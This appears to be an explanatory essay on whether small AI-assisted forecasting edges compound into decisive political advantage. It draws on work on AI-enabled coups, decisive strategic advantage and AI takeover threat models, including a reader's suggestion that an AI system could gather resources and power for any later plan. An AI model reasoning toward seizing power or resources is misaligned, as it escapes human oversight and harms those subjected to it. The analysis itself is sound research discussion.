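# Whether small predictive edges add up to decisive political advantage

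## What a predictive edge is and what is in dispute

A predictive edge is how much more accurate one actor's probability forecasts are than its rivals'. In politics, an actor with an edge can judge a little better when to bargain and when to wait. The open question is whether a small edge, used repeatedly, grows into a lead that nobody can resist, or whether most of it disappears before it does its holder much good.

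Suppose two factions, A and B, are in the capital of a country in crisis. Both have competent advisers and follow the same news. Faction A, perhaps because it has a better AI system, is slightly more accurate at predicting things like whether the finance minister will resign or whether the supreme court will block a decree. It is still often wrong, and after one day an observer could not tell from the results which faction had the better forecasts. It is much less obvious how much difference the better forecasts would make over a year of manoeuvring, or over the three days in which a government falls.

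### Measuring the edge

A probability forecast attaches a number to an event, such as a 70% chance that the minister resigns by Friday. A single outcome cannot show such a forecast to be right or wrong, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Over many forecasts accuracy becomes measurable. The usual yardstick is the Brier score, which goes back to a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out. (Brier's own version adds the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" together, so its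 scores come out twice as large.)

Suppose the two factions forecast four events for the coming week.

| Event | A's forecast | B's forecast | Happened? | A's squared gap | B's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister resigns | 80% | 70% | yes | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Court blocks decree | 30% | 40% | no | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Unions call a strike | 60% | 50% | yes | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Coalition partner walks out | 40% | 30% | no | 0.16 | 0.09 |
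| Average (Brier score) | | | | 0.1125 | 0.1475 |

A's measured edge is the difference, 0.035. B did better on the fourth question, and with only four questions the whole difference could be luck.

Real edges look small on this scale because every forecaster's score includes the uncertainty of the event itself. If an event has a true chance *p* and a forecaster states *f*, the expected squared gap between forecast and outcome is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term is the event's uncertainty, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If the true chance is 60%, forecasts of 65% and 75% both include 0.24 from the first term, and their own errors add 0.0025 and 0.0225. The better forecaster's error is a third as large, but the scores differ by only 0.02. The second term is zero when the forecaster states the true chance, so honest forecasts get the best expected score.

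A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. In a worked example by Kolassa, the forecasts are calibrated at 75%, since 9 of those 12 events took place, but not at 0%, since 2 of those 8 events also took place. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Brier listed ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have had perfect calibration and a score of 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, because the forecaster could tell wet occasions from dry ones. Similarly, a faction that knows only how often ministers resign in general can be well calibrated but cannot tell which ministers are more likely to resign.

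The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and learning the outcome. It is a few hours for tonight's vote in parliament, but it may be ten years for whether packing the courts will leave a president safer. In that time, a great deal can happen that nobody foresaw, and the forecaster gets no correction.

### What counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), summarizing the idea for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, described it as technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. Other writers have since tried to define it more exactly. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it as having an effective countermeasure to every move the opponents could make. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive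 Strategic Advantage*, instead requires the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology.

A decisive advantage can require a smaller lead in a struggle inside one country. There, the lead need only be large enough that rivals can no longer stop its holder from taking or keeping power in that state, even if foreign governments remain as strong as before. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats this case separately because outside powers could still prevent coup leaders who control only one state from making their rule permanent.

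A faction can win a contest that it might easily have lost, so winning does not prove that it had a decisive advantage. Grace asked readers whether anyone had ever gained such an advantage on a scale smaller than the world, and a commenter proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards were helped by epidemics and by local allies who far outnumbered them.

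Whether an edge is decisive also depends on how far behind the rivals are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that, when states compete to build advanced AI, a very capable system might be decisive against an opponent with today's technology but give no decisive advantage over one whose system is only slightly behind. A small predictive edge is by definition a lead over someone slightly behind, so something would have to enlarge it before it could become decisive.

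Power changes hands illegally in two main ways. In a military coup, officers use troops or the threat of force to remove the government, typically within hours or days. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups by military or other elites between 1950 and 2010. In an executive coup, also called a self-coup or *autogolpe*, a leader already in office gradually removes the checks on that office, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson gives as the fullest example Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020, though the coup could not be dated to any single day.

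### The arithmetic both sides start from

Suppose better forecasts let faction A win 55% of its contested decisions against faction B, where equal factions would each win half. This assumes that forecast accuracy, which a Brier score measures, leads to winning decisions, but a faction can forecast well and still choose badly or have no good option. Suppose also that whichever faction wins more decisions wins the struggle. A's chance of winning the struggle then depends heavily on how many decisions there are.

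| Chance of winning each decision | Ahead after 11 | Ahead after 101 | Ahead after 401 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 66% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A's expected lead grows faster than the random variation around it. With a 55% chance of winning each decision, A gains on average 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 of a win per decision, so its expected lead over *n* decisions is 0.1 × *n*. Lucky and unlucky results partly cancel, so the typical random swing (the standard deviation) is close to the square root of *n*. After 11 decisions, A's expected lead is about 1 and the typical swing is about 3, so the edge is hard to see. After 101, both are about 10. After 401, the expected lead is about 40 and the typical swing about 20, so B would need luck two standard deviations better than average to draw level.

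Because of the same square root, an edge one-fifth the size requires twenty-five times as many decisions to have the same effect. A faction that wins 51% of its decisions needs about 2,500 of them to reach the 84% chance of winning a majority that a 55% faction reaches with 101.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved this result for juries in 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger jury is more likely to reach the correct majority verdict, and the probability approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe the theorems that grew from this proof and now underpin one defence of democracy. The same mathematics applies when one faction judges many questions instead of many jurors judging one. But control of a state, unlike a jury's verdict, is not decided by a count of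 those judgments.

The 98% in the table holds only under conditions that the example takes for granted:

- There are many decisions. A faction that must settle everything in one weekend may get a dozen that matter, and with 11 the edge lifts its chances only from 50% to 63%.
- The decisions are independent. If all 101 turn on one judgement, say that the army will stay in its barracks, A wins them all or loses them all and its chance is back at 55%. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, raised the same difficulty for Condorcet: jurors in a courtroom all rely on one body of evidence, and adding jurors does not add evidence.
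- They carry equal weight. Should one decision outweigh all the others together, that one settles the matter, again at 55%.
- Every loss is survivable. In the example A can lose 180 times out of 401 and carry on. Politics has losses of that kind (Hugo Chávez went to jail after a failed coup in 1992 and won Venezuela's presidency six years later), but it also has ruin, a loss after which there are no further decisions, and the danger of ruin depends partly on how much an actor stakes each time, for which gamblers have a formula called the Kelly stake.
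- The edge lasts. If A wins at 55% for its first 20 decisions and at 50% for the remaining 81, its chance of finishing ahead is about 58%, where a lasting edge would have given it 84%.
- The rivals stand still. B does not buy the same forecasting system, imitate A's moves, or form an alliance with a third faction because A has started to win. Davidson and colleagues themselves grant that if everyone had the same AI capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check.

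The disagreement is over how closely politics meets these conditions, not over the arithmetic, and the answer may differ between military and executive coups. A military coup has short horizons, which favour the better forecaster, but it involves few decisions, and a wrong one can be fatal. An executive coup involves hundreds of decisions over several years, and many of its setbacks are recoverable, but the consequences of each step are harder to foresee over long horizons, and opponents have years to catch up.

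According to the compounding view, small edges applied over many decisions add up to a decisive advantage. Gwern makes a similar claim in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, that small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns. Davidson and colleagues describe a political mechanism, in which a leader with exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy could out-manoeuvre the courts, parties and officials who stand in the way. But they are describing systems well beyond the best human experts, which is a far larger gap than 55 to 45.

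The washing-out view is that noise, long horizons and rivals' responses cancel most of what small edges gain. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that the advantage of superior information processing shrinks as the horizon lengthens, until a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They compare an AI system that might seize control from humans with people who have capable AI tools of their own. A faction whose rivals lack comparable tools is in a better position than that AI system, at least until the rivals acquire them.

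## The case that small edges add up to decisive advantage

The argument that small edges compound is spread across several authors, most of whom write about AI and power in general and mention forecasting only in passing. The combined argument has five premises.

1. An edge applies to every decision. A faction that is better at predicting what people and institutions will do can use that skill when it picks allies, times a vote or judges whether a threat is serious.
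2. AI can supply judgement in bulk. Its owners can run as many copies of a system as their computers allow, and each copy can work much faster than a person.
3. Each gain brings resources that make the next one easier.
4. Struggles for power end within days, and forecasts work best over days.
5. Losers do not return. The winner can shut rivals out for good, so a temporary lead is enough.

If all five hold, the earlier example of a faction that wins 55% of its decisions understates the danger. Faction A's chances would improve with each win, and it would need to get far enough ahead only once.

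### Copies, speed and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of the superhuman AI strategists they describe, if each copy were as efficient as the human brain. For this range, they divide the company's expected computing power, about 10²³ operations per second, by estimates for the brain that run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The copies would work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American employee works about 1,800.

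They also expect such systems to think much faster than people. A system running day and night at ten times human speed does 30 eight-hour days of human thinking in one day. At a hundred times human speed, it does 300. In a three-day crisis, the faster system could do 900 working days of thinking, or about four years of an employee's time. But the same chips can run either many copies at human speed or fewer copies at a higher speed.

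They also explain how a leader might gain exclusive access to such systems. Once AI outperforms people at AI research, the leading developer could pull far ahead of its competitors, and a few executives or officials could then reserve the best systems for themselves.

They say very little about prediction. An appendix lists forecasting alongside strategy and persuasion as an area where AI might become superhuman, but they do not estimate how accurate its forecasts would be or claim that a small edge would be enough. They also say it is unclear how far AI will outdo people in these areas, partly because extra workers seem to help less with political strategy than with technological research. This weakens the premise about copies, because a million extra advisers asked whether a general will stay loyal may have no new information to use, while a million extra researchers can test more designs.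 When the host of AXRP asked how much evidence there already was of such abilities, Davidson first cited studies of AI persuasion, which is a different skill from prediction.

The advantage of speed is also limited. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even with superintelligent advisers, human brains and institutional schedules would hold back good decision-making. An adviser that finishes its analysis on Sunday still has to wait for parliament to vote on Tuesday.

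### How one gain leads to the next

*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI-enabled concentration of power would probably reinforce itself, because wealth buys political influence, and influence over information makes it harder for everyone else to see what is happening and resist. Its invented scenario, set in 2035, comes close to the idea of many small edges adding up. Company executives steer a powerful government council through "thousands of subtle nudges" in risk assessments and recommendations. But their AI systems draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate its options, so the executives control the advice that other people receive, which is a much stronger position than having slightly better forecasts.

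A simple model shows how reinforcement can turn a small edge into a permanent advantage. Suppose faction A has a 55% chance of winning the first decision. Each win raises its chance in the next decision by one percentage point, and each loss lowers it by one. Eventually one faction reaches 100%, typically after a little over a hundred decisions, and its rival never wins again. A reaches 100% in 84% of cases, or 58% if it starts at 51%.

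A faction with a fixed 55% chance is also ahead 84% of the time after 101 decisions, but its rival may be only a few wins behind, whereas with reinforcement the rival ends up powerless. So reinforcement can turn a small edge into a decisive advantage, but it can also do this with luck. Even if two forecasters were equally good, one would end up dominating the other, and in 16% of the struggles that start at 55%, the worse forecaster ends up with all the power. The model also assumes that nobody joins forces against whoever is winning.

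How fast a lead widens depends on how capabilities grow. If two developers' capabilities double at the same steady rate, a one-month lead always gives the same ratio between them. If the doublings come faster as capabilities improve, the ratio increases. Suppose a developer's capability is inversely proportional to the time left before it reaches some breakthrough. When the leader has 12 months left and its rival has 13, the leader is about 8% more capable. Eleven months later, when the leader has one month left and its rival has two, the leader is twice as capable.

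Some writers expect AI research to speed up in this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, and argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. That would widen a lead in technology, but it would widen a lead in political forecasting only if better technology also made politics more predictable.

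### A lead without a sudden jump

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage even if AI improves gradually, in many places at once. Many people who doubt that anyone will gain such an advantage expect this kind of progress, and Kokotajlo accepted that expectation.

Kokotajlo starts by applying the Elo ratings used in chess to military history. In chess, a lead of 400 points means winning about 90% of the time. By this rough measure, Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of only 0.3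 to 3 years would be equivalent to that 30-year lead.

A project could build up that lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project chooses which discoveries to keep private, and everyone can use the rest. Say the leader keeps six discoveries a year and its closest rival keeps five. The leader is then one discovery ahead after a year and four ahead after four years, even if the rest of the world publishes hundreds, because both projects can use those. If discoveries also speed up later research, the gap grows faster.

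The argument depends on secrecy. Kokotajlo expects spying and leaks to speed up much less than research does, because they still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but Kokotajlo thinks an AI project can keep secrets better than a whole economy can.

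A project that keeps its technology secret also gives up revenue, while competitors that sell theirs can reinvest what they earn. Kokotajlo replies that investors and parent companies already put up with years of losses, as Google's parent company did with the AI laboratory DeepMind. Rivals could form a coalition, but Kokotajlo expects AI research to be hard to share, and adds that a successful coalition could itself become the dominant project.

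Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, but described the case as an argument by analogy and did not express much confidence in it. The numbers are rough. In one scenario, a six-month lead equals 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. Six months at 10 to 100 times the historical pace would equal only 5 to 50 years, so Kokotajlo must be assuming that progress has sped up further by then.

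The account of how a modest lead can grow before anyone uses it is the part that helps the compounding view. But by the time that lead is decisive, it amounts to decades of weapons development and is no longer small. Forecasts are also harder to stockpile than inventions. A private forecast that the finance minister will resign by Friday is useless on Saturday. A faction could not accumulate forecasts, but it could build a better forecasting system over time, or accumulate the money and offices it won by using one.

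### The argument over chess and real life

The most direct exchange about small gaps in ability began with *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, in which the blogger titotal asked how many extra pieces an amateur would need to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Based on their ratings, titotal had about one chance in 1.3 million of winning with equal pieces. In the experiment, titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, won about half when it started without two bishops, and needed roughly 50 games to win once when it started without a rook. titotal concluded that enough resources can defeat superior intelligence, but granted that secrets, betrayal and a wider choice of strategies favour the more intelligent side in the real world.

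The essay also appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, as *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, and the comments turned to how much intelligence matters outside games. One reader argued that extra intelligence soon stops helping in noughts and crosses, because the game is so small that anyone can learn to draw against any opponent. The reader thought intelligence could help more in chess and vastly more in real life, where human beings are like a four-year-old playing a third game of chess and forgetting half the rules. As evidence that skill can outweigh resources, the reader noted that the Chinese government had far more money than OpenAI but could not match its language models at the time. Another reader objected that China had not devoted all that money to the task.

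Another commenter argued that the best chess programs may be close to perfect play, but real life is so far beyond human ability that "even a small intelligence advantage is probably decisive".

The commenter replied that people act under great uncertainty, so better judgement helps only on average over a very long time. It might make no difference in a single limited contest, such as a struggle for world domination. The commenter compared this with forecasting the weather on a single day a year from now. A much more intelligent forecaster would do little better than anyone else, and might find it easier to control the planet's weather than to predict it. In practice, plans also need a wide margin for error, and carrying out a more exact plan takes resources as well as intelligence.

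Someone answered that a more intelligent forecaster would still be much better at predicting the weather two days ahead. The sceptic said this was irrelevant because the imagined contest gave no credit for the two-day forecast. The sceptic's second example was an election, where a candidate has to plan a year ahead, but intelligence adds little to predicting tomorrow's polls from today's because most people can do that reasonably well. This is a problem for the premise about short struggles, because forecasts over a few days are more accurate for everyone, so the gap between a good forecaster and a fairly good one may be small.

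The two sides were partly answering different questions. One asked how far people are from playing well, and the other asked how much a single contest depends on playing well. Poker players have a great deal to learn, but a slightly better player still loses many hands, so a small advantage is not decisive just because people are far from mastery. The sceptic's "very long time" matters only because it usually contains many decisions. The better player's advantage would show just as clearly in a short struggle with as many decisions, if they were independent.

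Another commenter suggested that this might happen through speed. Chess players take turns, but in real life a much faster AI could make a thousand moves for each one its opponent makes. That would help only if each move were a separate chance to gain an advantage, and many important political moves can't go forward until other people respond.

Later chess programs have undermined titotal's result. Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will play as well as it does, so it doesn't try to set traps that only a weaker player would fall into. A newer program, LeelaQueenOdds, was trained against a model of strong human players and exploits their mistakes. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated in March 2025 that to break even with it when it started without a queen, a player needed a rating of about 2,550 in fast games on the chess site Lichess, where titotal was rated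 1,200.

This is good evidence that predicting an opponent's mistakes can make up for a large shortage of resources. It does not show that a small edge can do so, because LeelaQueenOdds is far better at chess than an amateur. LeelaQueenOdds also has complete information about the position, while a faction in a political crisis does not know what the army's commanders have said to one another.

### What is argued and what is assumed

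The premises with the most argument behind them are that AI can supply judgement in bulk and that gains lead to further gains. But the estimates of how many copies of an AI could run, and how fast, measure how much thinking AI could do, not how much better its political forecasts would be. The arguments that leads grow mostly concern technology and wealth.

The idea that an edge applies to every decision is largely an assumption. A system might be better at predicting court rulings, where there are thousands of past cases to learn from, but no better at predicting whether a particular colonel will obey an order.

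The premise that struggles end within days fits many military coups but not executive coups, which can take years.

Davidson and colleagues argue that winners could keep power permanently. Rulers today depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate, and AI could replace them. In the *AXRP* interview, Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because of widespread discontent. With enough automation, a regime might survive that kind of discontent. A faction whose only advantage is better forecasts would still need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, so it is an assumption that its defeated rivals would not return to power.

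## The case that small edges wash out

Barak and Edelman make the fullest argument that better forecasting eventually stops helping. They were writing about an AI takeover, but most of their reasoning concerns what anyone can foresee, so it applies equally to a faction whose advice is slightly better than its rivals'.

### Why skill counts for less at long horizons

Barak and Edelman's first example is weather forecasting. A large computer model forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule, such as assuming the average for the time of year. The model's lead shrinks over the following days, and for a day several months away the rule does just as well, because small errors in the first measurements have grown until they swamp the forecast. They expect the same in economies and politics, where outcomes depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict even one at a time.

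A toy calculation shows why skill extends the horizon so slowly. Suppose forecasting errors double every three days until they reach 100, the error of the simple rule. Faction B starts with an error of 10, and Faction A, which has better information, starts with an error of 5.

| Day | B's error | A's error | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
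| 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In an invented example, forecaster A starts with half of forecaster B's error, and both errors double every three days. B's forecasts stay useful for 10 days and A's for 13. A's lead grows for the first 10 days and disappears over the next three. Even if A started with a tenth of B's error, its forecasts would stay useful for only 20 days. Barak and Edelman claim only that small differences at the start can have large effects later, not that politics is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

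Skill makes the most difference in the middle of the table. On day 0 both factions forecast well, and from day 13 neither can beat the simple rule. Barak and Edelman cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer or that nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between.

Barak and Edelman then apply the idea to jobs. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can judge a national strategy with confidence until the country has tried it. Even then, people may disagree about whether it worked, as they do about Jack Welch's years running General Electric. So they expect AI to outperform people by a wide margin in engineering, but by much less, if at all, in running a company or a country.

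They imagine two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could soon check whether the share was rising. An AI chief executive might instead follow a plan like a chess program's queen sacrifice, which makes sense only as part of a huge tree of moves and countermoves. The company would benefit only if it followed the plan to the end, so its directors would have to trust the system blindly. In business or politics, unlike chess, an unforeseen event could make the plan useless.

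Such plans are also hard to learn. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a series of actions, and each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. The system will complete a 10-step series 35% of the time, but a 50-step series only about 0.5% of the time, so it will rarely find out what works. It also can't replay a constitutional crisis to try a different action, the way a chess program can return to a position and try another move. But a system can also learn without practice. One reader of the essay pointed out that language models trained only to predict the next word already know a good deal about how events unfold over longer periods.

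### What Swedish test scores show about leaders

If processing information matters less at long horizons, people who make long-term decisions should need less talent for it. Barak and Edelman look for this pattern in Sweden, where the military tested the reasoning of almost all young men, usually at 18, and scored it from 1 to 9. The average scores come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked the tests to records of people's jobs, earnings and election results.

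| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
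| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than politicians and chief executives, yet the heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. The test's top score, 9, is only two standard deviations above average, so no group's average could reach three. But nearly everyone in the top 0.1% would score 9, while the heads of large companies average 6.7.

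This shows who becomes a leader, but not how much a leader would gain from more skill. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on five unrelated qualities, including reasoning, and companies hire from the top 5% of people by their total score. The average hire would be only about 0.9 standard deviations above average in reasoning, close to the Swedish figure for large companies, because few people excel at all five. Yet better reasoning would help a chief executive as much as an equal improvement in any of the other four qualities.

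Other research on the Swedish tests fits this explanation fairly well. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) found that chief executives differ from other highly skilled professionals most in noncognitive ability, which has more to do with personality than reasoning. Chief executives' pay rose in nearly a straight line with cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height, with no obvious point at which more stopped helping, but the correlations were fairly low. In an earlier version, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2014) attributed less than a quarter of chief executives' extra pay to the three traits.

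According to Science Norway, the researchers think many of the cleverest workers may not want the job because they feel the money does not make up for the pressure and uncertainty. Barak and Edelman doubt that companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, because companies already pay enough that they could presumably hire them. But this assumes that boards can recognise a good strategist, and Barak and Edelman also say that people often disagree about how well a chief executive has done.

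The Swedish data also contains evidence for the other side. Scores rise with the size of the company, and Dal Bó and colleagues found that ability rises with political rank, from unsuccessful council candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. On their measures, which include leadership and earning power as well as reasoning, mayors and members of parliament are as able as people in elite professions. A commenter on the essay also questioned which jobs are really long-term. Many politicians are mainly trying to win the next election, while a mathematician may spend decades on a proof.

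In discussion with readers, one of the essay's two authors agreed that its point about chief executives might be its weakest. The executives' test scores cannot show what a strategist far beyond human ability would achieve. They are more useful for judging a small edge, because the differences between clever people are also small. Those differences seem to help leaders somewhat, though other qualities may matter more. Even this comparison is loose, because the military tested reasoning at 18, not political forecasting.

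### Finding one plan that works

The first commenter on the essay argued that an AI system needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a significant advantage. To rule this out, Barak and Edelman would have to show that every possible strategy fails, and their arguments are too informal for that.

But the planner also has to know which strategy will work. Suppose an AI system considers 1,000 plans, of which 10 would succeed. If it approves 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones, it ends up with 9 good plans and 99 bad ones. An approved plan then has only a one in twelve chance of working, though that is much better than the one in a hundred chance of a plan picked at random. A company testing advertisements could try all 108 and keep the ones that worked, but a faction attempting a coup may not survive its first failure.

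Another reader objected that economic growth and technological progress have followed long trends rather than varying randomly, so planning far ahead may be possible. One author replied that a fairly simple rule captures such trends best. If so, predicting them gives no faction much of an edge, because its rivals can use the same rule.

A leader may also be able to pursue a distant goal without forecasting that far ahead. One reader suggested that an AI system that knew the future was unpredictable could gather resources and power, which are useful for almost any later plan. A president planning an executive coup could do the same by forecasting which judge will retire this year or which party will support the next bill, and taking whatever gains are available. The president would soon learn whether each of these short-term forecasts was right.

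This weakens the case that small edges wash out in executive coups, because a struggle that lasts years can consist of many short-horizon decisions. But it is still hard to foresee whether the gains from those decisions will add up. A president might win every fight over the courts and thereby unite a divided opposition before the next election.

### Whether a coup falls within the useful range

Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will have a "sweet spot" at horizons that are not too long. Most military coups succeed or fail within days, so they seem to fall in the range where better forecasts help most.

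Whether a small edge matters depends on how fast errors grow. If errors in the toy calculation doubled every three hours instead of every three days, B's forecasts would become useless after ten hours and A's after thirteen. In a crisis where one regiment's choice can change what the others do, forecasting the third day might be as hopeless as forecasting the weather months ahead.

Even so, for three hours A's forecasts would still be of some use and B's would not. One reader similarly argued that predicting the weather one day further ahead than the enemy could greatly affect military strategy. A small edge could therefore decide a coup if the crucial moment fell within those three hours and A could act in time. In that case, one well-timed forecast would give A a decisive advantage, without many small gains having to add up.

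### The autocrat's calibration dilemma

Another reader thought AI would have a strategic advantage because it can take in so much information. The head of Amazon could read perhaps 1,000 pages of company reports in a day. The reader estimated that an AI system could take in about 30 million times as much and find patterns that summaries leave out. An autocrat could similarly use one to search police files, phone records and camera footage for signs of rebellion.

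In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that such a search runs into what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. The regime has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the system flags them. With a low threshold, it will punish many innocent people and may provoke a backlash, but with a high one it will miss real opponents.

When real threats are rare, even an accurate system flags mostly people who are not threats. In one example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are threats. If that means it flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else, it will probably catch all ten threats, but it will also flag about 10,000 other people. Only about one in every thousand people it flags is a threat.

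| Accuracy | False alarms | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 99.999% | about 10 | 1 in 2 |

A small edge makes little difference here, because a rival system with 99.1% accuracy would still raise about 9,000 false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true at a given level of accuracy, but a far more accurate system would raise far fewer false alarms. A second check would also help. If it were also 99% accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only about 100 innocent people would remain under suspicion. But a second system using the same data would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, and human investigators would take a long time to check 10,000 people.

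Accuracy is also hard to maintain because citizens adapt, and a system trained on their past behaviour may not recognise new forms of opposition. Once people learn which words or movements attract attention, they use coded language, wear masks or leave their phones at home. During protests against China's covid restrictions in November 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using any forbidden words.

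Officials distort the data as well. Local officials may hide unrest to protect their careers if national leaders demand stability, or exaggerate threats to look loyal and hard-working if those leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reasons to overstate their products' reliability.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give an example from Henan, China, in 2022. China was using a phone-based health code to control people's movements during the pandemic, and a red code could confine someone to their home. When customers of several rural banks planned to protest over a banking scandal, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them travelling. Anyone who later used the codes to track disease would have counted those customers as health risks.

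Surveillance can still strengthen a regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify known opponents, filter predictable messages and help investigators decide which leads to follow. Surveillance can also frighten people who overestimate what it can detect. A reputation for foresight may therefore give a ruler power even when the forecasts are poor, at least until people see them fail.

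In Iran, street cameras did not stop millions of people from joining protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime had enough armed men willing to shoot, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say it survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

### Advice on a few large decisions

The false-alarm calculation shows that a small improvement in accuracy will not let a regime find a handful of unknown opponents among a million people. That result matters much less to a leader who wants advice about a few named people. Suppose a president has 20 senior commanders, two of whom would desert in a crisis, and an AI system judges each commander correctly 80% of the time. On average, it will flag 1.6 of the deserters and 3.6 of the loyal commanders. About three in ten of the commanders it flags would desert, compared with one in ten commanders overall.

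That could help the president decide whom to watch, but it would be a poor reason to dismiss anyone, since most of those dismissed would be loyal and might then become enemies. The system also does not have to search for rare cases when it forecasts something like a close parliamentary vote, where either result is quite likely.

But distorted data affects small and large decisions alike. A general who intends to desert has good reason to seem loyal, and officers who suspect this may be afraid to report it. An AI system might analyze their reports more thoroughly than a human adviser would, yet still leave its users less informed than a rival faction whose members can speak freely to one another.

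## How large the edge is and how it fades with time

Late in 2026, the best public AI systems forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters. A faction that replaced a team of expert forecasters with one of these systems would get answers sooner and could ask many more questions, but recent tests suggest the answers would be hardly any more accurate.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has tested AI programs against people since 2024. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 events, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so no bot could be chosen because of lucky forecasts on the shared ones. It then combined each group's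 forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. All the questions resolved by the end of May.

The head-to-head score measures which team gave the actual outcome a higher probability, and by how much. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. If the professionals gave the right answer 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the bots score about −20. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

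| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

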